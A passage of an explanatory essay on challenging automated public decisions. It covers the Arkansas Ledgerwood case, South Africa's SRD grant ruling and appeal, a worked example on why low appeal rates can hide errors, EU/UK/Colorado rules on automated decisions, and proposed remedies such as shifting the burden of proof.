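A court can also temporarily block the use of a system. Arkansas began using a scoring method instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed, and some people lost many hours. Steven Bellovin's *Contestability* discusses the resulting case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, because the state had probably not given proper public notice of the method. They kept their care without first having to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

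### Joining others when the rule is wrong

Houston's school district warned that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. An individual appeal is a poor way to challenge a system like that. It is also a poor way to challenge a general rule, because an agency can give one person the benefit and keep applying the rule to everyone else.

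Two organisations therefore challenged the South African grant rules on behalf of the public: the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them in January 2025 in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The order changed the rules at several points:

| Rule | What Judge Twala ordered |
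|---|---|
| People can apply only online | SASSA must also accept applications at its offices |
| Any deposit can count as income | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| SASSA checks databases and bank accounts | Both kinds of check, as the regulations provided for them, are invalid |
| Appeals can't include new evidence | Appeals can include new evidence |

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people could remain listed as students or workers long after they stopped. The government argued that a programme this large needed protection against fraud and that a bank check was the most reliable evidence of someone's means, although SASSA had called the check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but found that these ones were intended to save money and excluded people who were entitled to the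 grant.

The finding that the rules excluded eligible people rests on strong evidence, because the government didn't answer the sworn statements of those affected. The finding about motive relies more on inference. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the rules changed in 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in recipients to the digital process. But the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the automated checks can't have caused the whole fall.

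Twala gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious (Damons (2025), in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons (2026), in *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November. An appeal normally suspends a court order in South Africa, so Nomsa may still be unable to rely on the victory more than three years after the case began.

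### Why few successful appeals don't prove accuracy

An agency may cite a low number of appeals as evidence that its system works. In a hypothetical example, a system refuses 10,000 people, and one refusal in five is wrong.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Refusals reversed | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The actual error rate is 20%, but the agency can truthfully say that fewer than 2% of people appealed and that reviewers reversed only 0.6% of its refusals. Most of the wrongly refused people didn't appeal, perhaps because they didn't know how, had no internet access or assumed that the computer was right. If reviewers could see only the original data, they might reverse just two decisions, and the agency could report that 99% of appeals had failed.

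The groups challenging the South African rules cited a 99% rejection rate as a "massive red flag", along with a 33% error rate in the database checks (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The rejection rate alone can't show whether the system is accurate, especially when appeals exclude new evidence. A high success rate on appeal doesn't prove that a system is bad either, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A better test is to pick refusals at random and investigate them fully. With 400 cases, the agency in the example could estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points.

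### What the UK and Colorado now provide

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which have applied since February 2026. Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Important decisions that software materially influences |
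| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity | Allowed |
| What the person can get | Meaningful information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest | Notice, an explanation of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review where commercially reasonable |
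| Can the person sue under it? | Yes | Yes | No, the attorney general enforces it |

The British change makes it easier for organisations to automate decisions, but it keeps the rights people use afterwards. A lender can now refuse someone by computer without showing that automation was necessary for a contract, as long as it provides the safeguards. The test of meaningful involvement should stop organisations from escaping the rules by having an employee click "approve" on every result. How well it does so largely depends on what regulators and courts count as meaningful, which ministers can also specify in regulations.

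Colorado's law covers more decisions because its duties apply even when a person is involved throughout. Its weaknesses are in enforcement. A company can argue that human review isn't commercially reasonable, and an applicant who disagrees can't sue under the law. The attorney general could pursue a company that refuses review to thousands of people, but is unlikely to take up one person's case. Neither law requires an organisation to suspend a harmful decision while reviewing it.

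### Stronger remedies

Lawmakers could put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system. SASSA would then have to show that the R800 was Nomsa's income. Under the current checks, an unexplained deposit is enough for a refusal. Robodebt did the opposite of this proposal by making people disprove debts based on averaged income. The objection is that agencies often can't know why someone received money, so a strict burden would let some false claims through. A fair compromise would require Nomsa to give a specific explanation, and SASSA would then have to disprove it or pay her.

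A rule could also suspend a system automatically when many appeals succeed. In the example above, reviewers reversed a third of the refusals they examined, so a limit of 25% would stop the system. But the agency could avoid suspension by making appeals harder to win. Banning new evidence would cut the success rate to about 1%. The agency could also settle strong cases before anyone ruled on them. A limit based on random checks would be much harder to manipulate, and it would include people who never appealed.

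Group actions can challenge the rule itself and spread the cost of experts. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for a group right to contest AI systems, so that affected communities would have rights of their own, not just be consulted. The South African case shows the value of this approach and its main drawback, delay. Courts could reduce the harm by ordering temporary changes, such as accepting new evidence in appeals, before they decide the harder questions about budgets.

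Caputo would have courts defer to agencies that audit their AI tools against set standards. This would reward agencies for testing, but it could hurt claimants if the audit missed the problem they complained about. An audit that compared error rates by race, for instance, might not reveal that the bank check counts other people's money. Courts should let claimants challenge what an audit covered as well as its results.

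An agency can also choose not to automate, an option the Lawfare article recommends considering first. This is easiest to justify where the relevant facts aren't in any database, as with the purpose of Nomsa's R800. Staff are slower and have biases of their own, and assessing millions of claims by hand every month would be very expensive. An agency could still use software to approve clear cases and leave every refusal to a person. Some eligible people would wait longer, but no one would lose a benefit solely because software misclassified a deposit.
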